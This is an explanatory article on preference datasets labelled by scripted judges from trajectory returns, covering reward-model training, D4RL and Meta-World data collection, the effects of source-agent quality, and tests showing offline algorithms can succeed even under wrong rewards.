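# Preference datasets labelled automatically from trajectory returns, for offline preference learning

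## What these datasets are and why a program does the labelling

Automatically labelled preference datasets contain pairs of recordings of an agent's behaviour, most often a simulated robot's. A computer program with access to the simulated task's reward function adds up the reward in each recording and marks the one with the higher total as better. Researchers use these datasets to develop and compare methods of preference-based reinforcement learning, which train an agent from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In a real application, people would make those comparisons.

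Take a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk forward and earns, at each step, a reward equal to its forward speed. Two short recordings might look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Walk B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Walk B starts faster, then stumbles. Its rewards add up to 2.8, against 4.2 for walk A, so the program labels A as better. A learning method receives the two recordings and that label, but not the ten individual rewards. The figures are invented and real recordings are longer, but this kind of reward is common. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah whose reward rises in proportion to its forward speed, and compared recordings of 200 steps.

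### The basic terms

A *state* describes the simulated world at one moment. For a walking robot, it consists mainly of the positions and speeds of the robot's parts. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as applying a force at each joint, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the task assigns to each step. Papers call it the ground-truth reward when the function that computes it is built into the simulator.

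A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a *segment* is a short part of a trajectory. The *return* is the sum of the ground-truth rewards over a trajectory or a segment. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without further interaction with the environment. A *preference label* marks one of two segments as better, or marks the pair as a tie.

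The program that assigns these labels has several names in the literature, including scripted teacher, simulated teacher, synthetic labeller and oracle. The term *automated judge* covers all of them.

### From a label to a reward model

Most methods use the labels to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step. Training it requires a formula that links predicted rewards to choices. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to segments of behaviour. Write R̂(A) for the sum of the rewards that the network predicts over segment A. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A to B is then

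$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A) + \exp \hat R(B)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The formula has no discounting within the segment, so a reward counts the same whether it comes early or late.

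The network's weights are then adjusted to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\right]$$

The two weights μ encode the label. They are 1 and 0 when A is better, 0 and 1 when B is better, and one half each for a tie.

Suppose an untrained network predicts a total reward of 1.0 for walk A and 1.5 for walk B, and the judge preferred A. The network gives that verdict a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.38, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.38, or 0.97. Training raises the predicted reward of steps like those in A and lowers that of steps like those in B. If the totals move to 2.6 and 0.6, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

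A network that reproduced the ground-truth rewards exactly would predict totals of 4.2 and 2.8 and do slightly worse, with a probability of 0.80 and a loss of 0.22. The judge's verdict is certain, so the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap widens, and these labels do not fix the scale of the learned reward. They do not fix its zero point either, because adding 1 to every predicted reward adds 5 to both totals and leaves the probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and constant spread before training a policy on them.

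A single label comparing two five-step walks gives no direct information about which steps were good. The network has to infer that from many pairs in which similar steps appear alongside different ones. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that comparisons can suffice in theory. Under standard assumptions, the bound on their algorithm's shortfall from the best policy is proportional to H²√(C/n), where H is the number of steps in a trajectory, n the number of labelled examples, and C a measure of how poorly the recorded data cover what the best policy would do. A learner given the return of every trajectory has the same rate, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. If H doubles, the bound requires sixteen times as many examples for the same shortfall. The proof also assumes that labels are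 drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it does not cover a labeller that always picks the trajectory with the larger return.

### Two files and the usual pipeline

Every study of this kind needs a large file of behaviour with no rewards attached and a much smaller file of labelled pairs, each stored as two segments and a verdict. For each simulated environment, Yang and colleagues used 5,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, five million steps in all, and 2,000 labelled pairs. With segments of 200 steps, those pairs cover at most 16 per cent of the recorded steps. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used only 60 labelled pairs per run, with segments of 50 steps.

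Public offline datasets usually store the ground-truth reward for each step. Anyone building a preference dataset from them has to give the labelling program these rewards while hiding them from the learner. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) makes this separation explicit. It uses its label-generating models only to build the datasets, and the agent never has access to them in training or in use.

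Deleting the rewards may not remove all information about the task. In many robot simulations, an episode stops when the robot falls over, so the length of a recording still reveals something about the task. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their robot tasks and replaced them with a penalty in the reward function, which the agent had to learn from the labels.

Zhou and Biyik's experiments follow the standard pipeline. They took trajectories from D4RL, a public collection of offline reinforcement learning datasets, and labelled pairs of segments based on their returns, with some randomness in the labels. They fitted several reward models to these labels and attached the models' average predicted reward to every step in the trajectory file. This relabelling turns the problem into ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained a policy on the relabelled file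 with Implicit Q-Learning, a widely used offline algorithm, and measured its return in the simulator.

The resulting policies performed as well as one trained on the ground-truth rewards, or slightly worse. They also performed about equally well, although their reward models differed in how well they predicted held-out labels. A good policy is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model. The evidence is weaker still because even a constant reward gives good results on some offline datasets, as Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

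Some methods skip the reward model and learn the policy more directly from the preferences. Examples are Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization, Contrastive Preference Learning and the method Yang and colleagues propose.

### Why researchers replace people

A single human label is cheap. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds on an average comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing in one Atari training run. At those prices, a team can easily afford to train one agent from human judgements.

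Comparing methods takes many more labels. Zhou and Biyik's main experiment covered five methods in two versions each, on 12 tasks, with 12 repetitions that differed only in their random numbers. At 60 labels a run, this comes to 86,400 answers if each run uses its own questions. A person working at the contractors' pace would need between 72 and 120 hours, and would have to start again whenever the researchers changed a setting. In half of those runs, the program also chose each question based on earlier answers, so a person would have to wait while it computed the next one. An automated judge answers at once. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) say they did without people in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, because real human input makes it too hard to evaluate candidate algorithms quickly.

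Human labelling is also hard to repeat. Christiano and colleagues averaged their robot results over five runs when a program gave the labels, but had only one run per task with human labels. On the hopping robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule. They also suspected that contractors who labelled the same run had applied inconsistent standards. A program applies one rule throughout, and if it adds random errors by design, a stored random seed will reproduce them.

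The remaining reason to use a program is that the reward function behind the labels is known. Christiano and colleagues call preferences "generated by" a reward function when the segment with the larger sum of reward is always preferred. An agent that has learned such preferences well should earn a high return under that same function, which researchers can measure. Lee and colleagues score the preference-trained agent by dividing its average return by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, so average returns of 450 and 500 give a score of 0.9. Researchers can't calculate this score for a human annotator's preferences because they have no access to the annotator's reward function.

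This confines the tests to tasks that already have a reward function, which are the tasks that need preference learning least. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the ultimate purpose of human feedback as solving tasks that have no reward function. They also trained a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 of their own judgements, and could check whether it had worked only by watching video.

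### How the practice took hold

Synthetic feedback is older than deep reinforcement learning from preferences. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli tested a method for learning from trajectory comparisons on answers generated by their own statistical model. Christiano and colleagues later applied the idea to neural networks and harder tasks. Besides human raters, they used a synthetic oracle, which labelled the segment with the higher reward as the preferred one. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 of these labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, and training on 1,400 worked slightly better. They tentatively suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, and so guides the agent sooner.

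Researchers first used the oracle as a comparison for human labels, but soon used it in place of them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also used error-free synthetic preferences in their work on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In 2021, Lee and colleagues wrote that earlier work had used perfect simulated preferences to avoid the cost of human input. They objected that real people are less consistent, and B-Pref added simulated judges that make various kinds of error.

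In all of this work, the agent kept acting during labelling, so the judge could label new behaviour throughout. Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model only to comparisons gathered at the start, and it worked badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that feedback generally has to be given throughout training rather than only at the start.

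Offline preference learning gets all its preference labels up front, or at least draws every comparison from a fixed dataset. This is workable because the policy learns from the same recordings as the reward model, and offline algorithms discourage it from straying far from them, so it has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors where there are no labels. Shin and colleagues formalised the problem in 2023. Their learner has a fixed set of trajectories, which may come from random behaviour or other tasks, and a small number of comparisons between snippets of them. It needs no simulator or physical robot during training, which made it attractive for applications where trial and error is slow or dangerous.

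Offline preference learning kept the scripted teacher, which is still the norm. Yang and colleagues used one to label their 16 main tasks, and they describe a budget of 2,000 pairs as standard for benchmarks in the field. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human labels for each task from which their system learned. But they checked the labels it generated for new tasks against those of a scripted teacher that adds up the ground-truth reward, which they call standard practice.

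Some offline papers still use human labels. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced judgements for its D4RL walking and maze tasks, and Yang and colleagues added tests on human-labelled recordings of a robot hand turning a pen and a robot arm pressing a button.

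## Collecting trajectories from agents of differing quality

In simulation, the trajectories to be labelled usually come from trained agents. The builder of the dataset decides which agents to use, how skilled they should be and how much data each one contributes. These choices limit what a learner can get from the labels, because the labels can only compare behaviour that the agents produced.

### Why the quality has to vary

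If two segments have almost the same return, a judge that allows ties will label them as tied, while one that doesn't will label one as better based on a difference too small to matter. If the returns are very far apart, the label rules out very few candidate reward functions, because almost any sensible one ranks a skilled walk above random twitching.

Suppose a walking robot's reward is the distance it covers minus c times the effort it spends. The judge uses c = 0.3, and the learner has to work out c from the labels. Take four invented segments:

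| Segment | Distance | Effort | Return at c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Random | 2 | 50 | −13 |
| Half-trained A | 60 | 20 | 54 |
| Half-trained B | 66 | 50 | 51 |

The expert beats the random agent for every non-negative c, so that label, or a thousand more from similar pairs, would not narrow the range of c. A beats B only if c is above 0.2, and the expert beats A only if c is below 2, so those two labels together put c between 0.2 and 2.

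Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, analyse the general case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each preference then excludes all the weights on one side of a plane. If the planes lay at random, each label would remove about half of the remaining possibilities, and removing x per cent of them would take

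$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

labels. Seven would be enough to remove 99 per cent. The authors add that nobody can sample such random constraints in practice, and they try to approximate them by generating varied behaviour. A dataset of experts and random agents is a long way from this ideal. Its pairs all give nearly the same plane, so each new label removes little that the first had not already removed.

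Agents of differing skill do not always produce segments with different returns. If a task gives a reward only at the goal, two segments that miss the goal both have a return of zero, even if one agent was heading straight for it and the other was moving away. Yang and colleagues had this problem in a maze task in which a small ball must reach a given room. Hardly any of their recordings earned reward, and their usual tie rule would have labelled most pairs as ties. For that maze, they dropped the rule and labelled the segment with the higher return as preferred, however small the difference.

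### D4RL's graded datasets

Most offline preference-learning papers have taken their trajectories from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). For three simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the HalfCheetah, D4RL groups trajectories by the agent's skill. Most of this data comes from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns by acting and stores its past steps in a replay buffer.

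| Set | Where the behaviour comes from | Steps per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| Medium | One policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| Medium-replay | The replay buffer up to the medium level | 100,930 to 200,920 |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker behaviour | 2,000,000 |
| Expert | A fully trained policy | About 1,000,000 |

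The medium and medium-replay sets are easy to confuse. All of the medium data comes from one policy with fixed skill, while the medium-replay data was collected throughout a policy's training, starting with its first random movements.

"Medium" has no agreed meaning. Fu and colleagues say only that they stopped training D4RL's medium policy early. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) puts its performance at about a third of the expert's, and *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) puts it at about half. Other benchmarks use different thresholds. For example, the medium-replay data in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stops when the agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

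The returns are a better guide than the names. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* lists the average and best return of a trajectory in several of the D4RL sets:

| Robot | Expert, average | Expert, best | Medium-replay, average | Medium-replay, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,656 | 11,252 | 3,093 | 4,985 |
| Hopper | 3,511 | 3,759 | 467 | 3,193 |
| Walker2d | 4,921 | 5,012 | 683 | 4,132 |

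In the expert sets, the average return is only 2 to 7 per cent below the best, so two whole trajectories will usually have similar returns. Returns vary much more in the replay data, but for Hopper and Walker2d the average is only about 15 per cent of the best, so good trajectories are rare and a randomly drawn pair will often consist of two poor ones.

The same list gives the number of trajectories and steps in each set. By these counts, a Hopper trajectory averages 973 steps in the expert set and 197 in medium-replay, because an episode ends when the robot falls. Cutting 200-step segments from the replay data would therefore lose many of the early falls, which are the clearest examples of bad behaviour. The list gives 402,000 steps for the Hopper replay set, twice as many as the table by Fu and colleagues, most likely because it covers a later version of the files.

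Adding data from a skilled agent does not always help a learner. Fu and colleagues tested offline algorithms with the true rewards and found that, for every robot except Hopper, scores were roughly the same on medium-expert data as on medium data, even though half of the medium-expert data came from an expert.

Besides trajectories from trained agents, D4RL includes maze trajectories in which a planner steers the agent, and 25 human demonstrations for each of its robot-hand tasks.

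### Replay buffers and mixtures for robot-arm tasks

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces new datasets for its method, LiRE, partly because offline algorithms can do well on D4RL even with wrong rewards. Most of the tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open drawers and press buttons.

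Their medium-replay sets follow D4RL. For each task, they trained SAC on the ground-truth reward with three random seeds and kept the replay buffers. They meant to stop training when the average success rate was near 50 per cent, but they measured it only every 50,000 steps, and some agents improved quickly between measurements. The final rate ranged from 32 per cent on the sweep task to 78 per cent on lever-pull.

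These rates describe the agents at the end of collection. The buffers also contain their earlier attempts, so a typical recording is probably worse. The agents do not need to have mastered the task, because an offline algorithm can combine good stretches from different attempts. Trained on the sweep data with the true rewards, Implicit Q-Learning succeeded 98 per cent of the time, three times as often as the final agents. On box-close, it reached 93 per cent, compared with the final agents' 46 per cent.

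The medium-expert sets have a more elaborate recipe. Each contains 600 trajectories:

- 50 from the expert policy that Meta-World provides for the task;
- 50 from the same expert with the objects and the goal in other random positions;
- 100 from the expert for a different Meta-World task;
- 200 from a random policy;
- 200 from a policy that takes each action from the expert or the random policy, with equal probability.

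Choi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to all of these policies, including the experts.

Despite the name, only 50 of the trajectories, a twelfth of the total, show the expert doing the task in its standard arrangement. A random pair of trajectories includes at least one of these about 16 per cent of the time. Policies trained on this data with the true rewards succeeded 65 per cent of the time on box-close and 85 per cent on sweep, which is worse than those trained on the replay data. The two kinds of dataset differ in both size and composition, so the gap does not show which matters more.

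Which method performs better can depend on how the trajectories were collected. With 500 labels on the box-close replay data, LiRE succeeded 52 per cent of the time and Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization 10 per cent. On the medium-expert data for the same task, LiRE succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization. A result on trajectories from a single source is therefore weak evidence that a method is better in general.

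### Many episodes from one half-trained policy

A dataset can also get its variety from a single agent. For six Meta-World tasks, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) trained a SAC policy to a success rate of roughly 50 per cent and then recorded 2,500 episodes with it. The policy chose its actions with some randomness, and the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 and varied the goal and the arm's starting position. They cut 64-step segments from these episodes and labelled them by regret instead of return.

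A policy that succeeds about half the time is a sensible choice for collecting pairs with one success and one failure. If the policy succeeds with probability p, two random episodes form such a pair with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where half of all pairs are mixed. At a 95 per cent success rate, fewer than one pair in ten is mixed.

The actual success rates again differed from the target. In the finished datasets they ranged from 16 per cent for pressing a button to 60 per cent for opening a drawer. In the button-pressing dataset, only 26 per cent of random episode pairs would contain one success and one failure. The success rates count recorded episodes, so they are not directly comparable with those of Choi and colleagues, which describe an agent at the end of its training.

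Hejna and colleagues also changed Meta-World so that the agent can see the goal's position, which is normally hidden. They did this because two recordings that look identical to the learner can earn different rewards if a hidden goal moves.

Using one policy to collect the trajectories prevents a reward model from fitting the labels by identifying which policy produced each segment, but it narrows the dataset's coverage. All the segments show the same policy's behaviour, plus noise, so the dataset will lack any way of doing the task that this policy never uses.

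### Exploration without a task reward

Yang and colleagues' main experiments use trajectories from ExORL, a public dataset collected by exploring agents. The agents that produced these trajectories received no task rewards. Instead, Random Network Distillation rewarded them for reaching states that a neural network still predicted badly, usually because they had rarely been there.

One set of trajectories can serve several tasks, because each new task needs only new labels. For a simulated walker, the researchers used the same trajectories for standing, walking, running and flipping, and changed only the reward function used to label them.

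The drawback is that very little of the behaviour is good at any particular task. Yang and colleagues call this a low-quality setting, and the five earlier offline preference methods they tested did badly in it. Averaged over the four walker tasks, those methods had returns between 233 and 254, while Yang and colleagues' own method reached 763. Their method first learns a general representation of how the world behaves from the unlabelled recordings, and may depend less on finding skilled examples in them. The gap could be quite different on recordings from half-trained agents.

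### Ranking by return or by source agent

In the datasets above, the agents' skill affects which trajectories are judged, but the label depends on the behaviour itself. One can also label a pair by its source, always preferring the trajectory from the better agent. This requires no reward function, only a reason to believe that one agent is better than the other.

D-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced alongside their analysis of planes, creates such a ranking on purpose. It trains a policy to copy a set of demonstrations, then runs that policy with several levels of random noise and records trajectories at each level. For any two trajectories from different levels, it labels the one with less noise as preferred. The labels train a reward model in the usual way, but the final policy learns by acting in the environment.

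The accuracy of the labels depends on the assumption that more noise makes the behaviour steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. The original experiments show that the approach can work, since the final policies often performed much better than the demonstrations.

An earlier method, T-REX, also uses agents of rising quality, but its main experiments rank the trajectories by true return. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on the ground-truth reward for 500 training steps, saved a copy every five steps, and recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each copy. They kept only the trajectories with the lowest returns, to test whether the learner could outperform its examples. The smallest set for HalfCheetah had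 nine trajectories.

Nine trajectories make only 36 pairs, so the researchers trained on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments cut from them. Each segment inherited its trajectory's rank, regardless of what happened in those 50 steps. In a separate experiment, they came closer to ranking by source and learned good policies from the trajectories of a novice that improved over time, with some setbacks.

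Labelling by return and labelling by source can disagree. For example, a strong walking agent might average a return of 250 per episode and a weak one 100. In one episode the strong agent trips and finishes with 120, and in another the weak agent finds a good rhythm by luck and finishes with 240. Labelling by return ranks the weak agent's episode higher, while labelling by source still favours the strong agent's.

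A 50-step segment of the strong agent's trajectory, taken from before the trip, has a return of 18. A segment of the same length from a slow part of the weak agent's trajectory has a return of 9.

| Rule | What it compares | Preferred segment |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the segment | 18 and 9 | Strong agent's |
| Return of the whole trajectory | 120 and 240 | Weak agent's |
| Rank of the source agent | Average of 250 and average of 100 | Strong agent's |

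The first and third rules agree here only by chance. If the strong agent's segment had included the trip, the source rule would still have labelled that segment as preferred.

Such disagreements become more common as the agents become more alike. Suppose each agent's returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80. If the averages are 250 and 100, the weaker agent has the higher return in about 9 per cent of random pairings. If the averages are 50 apart, this rises to about 33 per cent. Ranking by source is therefore least accurate on close pairs, where a correct label would usually be most informative.

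Some errors of this kind may be tolerable, since Brown and colleagues report that T-REX still performs well when its rankings are quite noisy. But a builder with access to the reward function has little reason to accept them, because the return measures the recorded trajectory itself and the same reward function will later score the trained policy. Ranking by source makes more sense when there is no reward function.

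### How the choice of agents can go wrong

A reward model may learn to recognise an agent instead of judging how well it does the task. This could happen through the mechanism Brown and colleagues describe for D-REX, in which features common in noisy trajectories lower the learned reward, features common in clean ones raise it, and features equally common in both have no effect. The mechanism works as long as the features that separate the agents are the ones that matter for the task.

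If every expert in a dataset moves smoothly and every weak agent moves jerkily, a reward model that rewards only smooth movement would fit the labels, even though they come from returns. A policy trained on that model could then earn a high learned reward by standing still.

This danger is an inference from how the method works, and there is evidence that it doesn't always occur. In the T-REX experiments, the learned rewards correctly predicted the returns of trajectories that were much better than any in the training data. A model that had only memorised styles would struggle to do this. Some of the mixtures above should also reduce the risk. In Choi and colleagues' medium-expert sets, the expert for another task moves with purpose but does the wrong thing, so purposeful movement alone is a poor predictor of return. Adding noise to every policy has a similar effect, because it makes even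 the experts' movements jerky.

A second danger is that good states are missing from the data, as Yang and colleagues' maze task shows. The ball starts in the top-left room and has to reach the centre of one of four rooms, but the exploring agent rarely visited some regions. Their method had an average return of 927 for the top-left goal and 6 for the bottom-right one, where none of the five earlier preference methods got above 78. Methods that received true rewards also did poorly there, with a best average of 236, so better labels alone would not have solved the problem. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the uneven coverage, together with the limited information in short segments.

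Missing states are a more serious problem than missing successful trajectories. One of D4RL's kitchen datasets has no trajectory that completes the task, but it has segments that complete parts of it, and Fu and colleagues designed it to test whether an algorithm can combine them. If no agent ever went near the goal, the dataset has no segments that an algorithm could combine to reach it.

The third problem is circularity. Choi and colleagues trained their SAC agents on the ground-truth reward that the judge later used for the labels, and the T-REX team trained its agent on the reward that it used for ranking. The agents' access to the reward is well documented, but its effect on preference learning is inferred. As an agent trains on a reward, it spends more of its time in states where that reward is high, so the recordings contain information about the task before the judge labels them.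 An offline algorithm that stays close to the recorded behaviour may learn some of this information even if the reward model is poor.

Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this worry about circularity. The offline algorithms they tested did best on data from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and they warned that benchmarks built mostly on such data can give a misleading sense of progress. However, their tests used rewards instead of preferences, and the algorithms' designers had mostly worked with data from such policies. Circularity also doesn't make the labels useless, since on Choi and colleagues' replay data, policies trained on deliberately wrong rewards did far worse than those trained on the true reward.

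The circularity matters most when someone wants to apply a result to a task that has no reward function. Nobody could have trained a series of progressively better agents on such a task, and the available recordings might come from people, hand-written controllers or agents trained for something else. Exploration data is closer to that situation but has the poor coverage seen in the maze.

### What to record about each source agent

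Names such as "medium-expert" leave out most of what a later user needs to know. For each agent, a builder should store:

- the learning algorithm, the random seed, and the number of training steps at which the agent was saved;
- the reward it was trained on, and whether the judge uses the same one;
- its measured success rate or average return, along with the spread, and whether these figures describe the agent at the end of training or the recordings in the file;
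- how many trajectories and steps it contributed, and how long the trajectories are;
- the kind and amount of noise added to its actions, and whether the policy itself chose actions at random;
- the task it was performing, including the positions of objects and goals, and any changes to the environment;
- the version of the simulator and, for borrowed recordings, of the public dataset.

Measured success rates need to be reported because they can differ widely from the targets. Both teams that aimed for about 50 per cent success missed it by more than 25 percentage points on at least one task, and readers can tell only because the teams published the actual figures.

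Each trajectory should also have an identifier for the agent that produced it, kept out of the reward model's input. Researchers can then test the reward model separately on pairs from the same agent and on pairs from different agents. If it predicts the judge's labels well on pairs from different agents but no better than chance on pairs from the same agent, it has probably learned to tell the agents apart.

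## Checking that the reward matters in the chosen data

A dataset can have a good mix of agents and accurate labels and still be useless for testing preference learning. On some recordings, an offline algorithm learns a good policy even when the reward is zero, constant, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. A high score on such data is no evidence that a method learned from the preferences, since a method that ignored them could score just as high.

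Before labelling any pairs, a dataset builder can check whether the reward matters by training policies on the data with deliberately wrong rewards and measuring their true return. If those policies do nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, the data are unsuitable for comparing preference methods.

### Constant and zero rewards on D4RL

Shin and colleagues ran this check on 17 D4RL datasets, training policies on each with the true rewards, with zero rewards, and with a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. They tried four offline algorithms, but their table gives results only for Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR). AWR imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to a higher return than usual from the same state. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and AWR becomes plain imitation, or behaviour cloning.

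They summarise the results as a degradation percentage:

$$D = 100 \times \frac{\max\left(T - \max(C, Z, P),\ 0\right)}{T - \min(C, Z, P)}$$

Here T, C and Z are the returns of the policies trained on true, constant and zero rewards. P comes from a column headed "random" and has the same value for all five HalfCheetah datasets, so it is most likely the return of a policy that acts at random.

| Dataset | Random policy | True | Constant | Zero | Degradation |
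|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 44.8 | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 57.7% |
| halfcheetah-random | −285.8 | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 3,830.2 | 4.6% |
| hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-expert | −285.8 | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | 0.0% |

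In flow-merge-random, a traffic-control task, the random policy is the best of the three alternatives and the constant reward is the worst, so the degradation is (160.3 − 117.0)/(160.3 − 85.2), or 57.7 per cent. For halfcheetah-medium-replay it is (4,138.2 − 3,934.7)/(4,138.2 + 285.8), or 4.6 per cent, so a constant reward gave 95.4 per cent of the improvement over random behaviour that the true reward gave. On hopper-medium-replay, the constant reward scored higher than the true one, 1,127 to 1,046.

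Shin and colleagues later trained policies on learned rewards, using five ways of choosing which pairs to label. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, all five scored between 94.0 and 100.0, but this is weak evidence of learning, because the zero and constant rewards in the table above score 93.0 and 95.4 on the same scale. The scores of 44.4 to 86.4 on maze2d-medium are much better evidence, since the zero and constant rewards score below 0 there.

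The main tests use the datasets with a degradation of more than 20 per cent: two mazes, the traffic task, halfcheetah-random and one of the kitchen datasets. Halfcheetah-random is borderline, since its degradation is 19.98 per cent when calculated from the printed figures.

The table is a limited guide to other work. Each figure is an average over three seeds, with no measure of spread, and another algorithm could give different results. A degradation of zero can also mean that the algorithm failed with every reward. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR's policy had a return of only 467.8 with the true rewards, while trajectories in D4RL's expert data average more than 10,000, so that row is very little evidence of whether the reward matters.

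In two of the three kitchen rows, the printed percentage also doesn't match the returns. For kitchen-complete, the returns with true and zero rewards both appear as 0.3, which would give a degradation of 0, but the table has 25.0 per cent. Rounding could explain this, because returns of 0.34 and 0.255 would both appear as 0.3 and give 25 per cent. For kitchen-mixed, the return was 0.5 with the constant reward and 0.3 with the true one, so the formula has to give 0 even allowing for rounding, but the table has 16.7 per cent.

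### How a wrong reward can produce a good policy

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace the effect to a combination of cautious algorithms and favourable data.

An offline algorithm can't try actions, so it can't correct itself when it overestimates one that is missing from the data. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic. They lower the estimated value of actions that lead to unrecorded situations, or they keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. An action's value includes everything expected to follow it, so the penalty lowers the value of even a well-recorded action if it leads out of the data twenty steps later. The policy learns to stay within the data for as long as possible, a tendency that Li and colleagues call the survival instinct.

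They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on a reward r̃, right or wrong, approximately solves this problem:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

V_r̃ is policy π's expected discounted sum of the given reward. V_c is the same sum for a cost c, which is 1 for any state-action pair absent from the data and 0 otherwise. Because the cost is never negative, the constraint rules out every policy that would reach such a pair. The reward only affects the choice among the remaining policies. If all of those are good at the real task, optimizing even a wrong reward will yield a good policy.

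The way people collect data often causes this. When a simulated robot falls, the recording stops, so there are no data about what comes next, and the robot can stay within the data only by continuing to walk.

An invented example shows why even a reversed reward may do no harm. Suppose a walker's true reward is 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to anything outside the data. The table compares walking forever with falling after 20 steps.

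| Reward given | Walk on | Fall, with nothing recorded afterwards | Fall, recorded as an ending worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (+1 per step) | 100 | −145.4 | 18.2 |
| Zero | 0 | −163.6 | 0 |
| Reversed (−1 per step) | −100 | −181.8 | −18.2 |

If a fall leads outside the data, continuing to walk has the higher value under all three rewards. The last column shows what changes if the dataset marks the fall as the end of the episode, with no further gains or losses. Under a reversed reward, falling then has the higher value because it stops the losses early. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards.

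The way recordings end can also help a wrong reward perform well. With a positive constant reward, a longer recording has a higher return, so AWR gives its actions more weight. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step before the robot falls, so a constant reward reproduces part of it. This probably explains why the constant reward performed best on hopper-medium-replay.

Li and colleagues describe other kinds of favourable data. If an expert produced all the recordings, the agent can only stay within them by acting like the expert. In tasks with a goal, a dataset may mark success as a final state where the agent can stay forever, while failed attempts run out of time. They illustrate this with a small grid world that has a key to reach and lava to avoid. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key whether the rewards were zero, random or reversed, although behaviour cloning on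 the same data failed.

The theory leaves out the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, and it assumes that the data cover what the best policy would do. The proofs apply to several pessimistic algorithms but not to Implicit Q-Learning, the algorithm that most offline preference studies use. The evidence for Implicit Q-Learning comes from experiments.

### Five algorithms on wrong rewards

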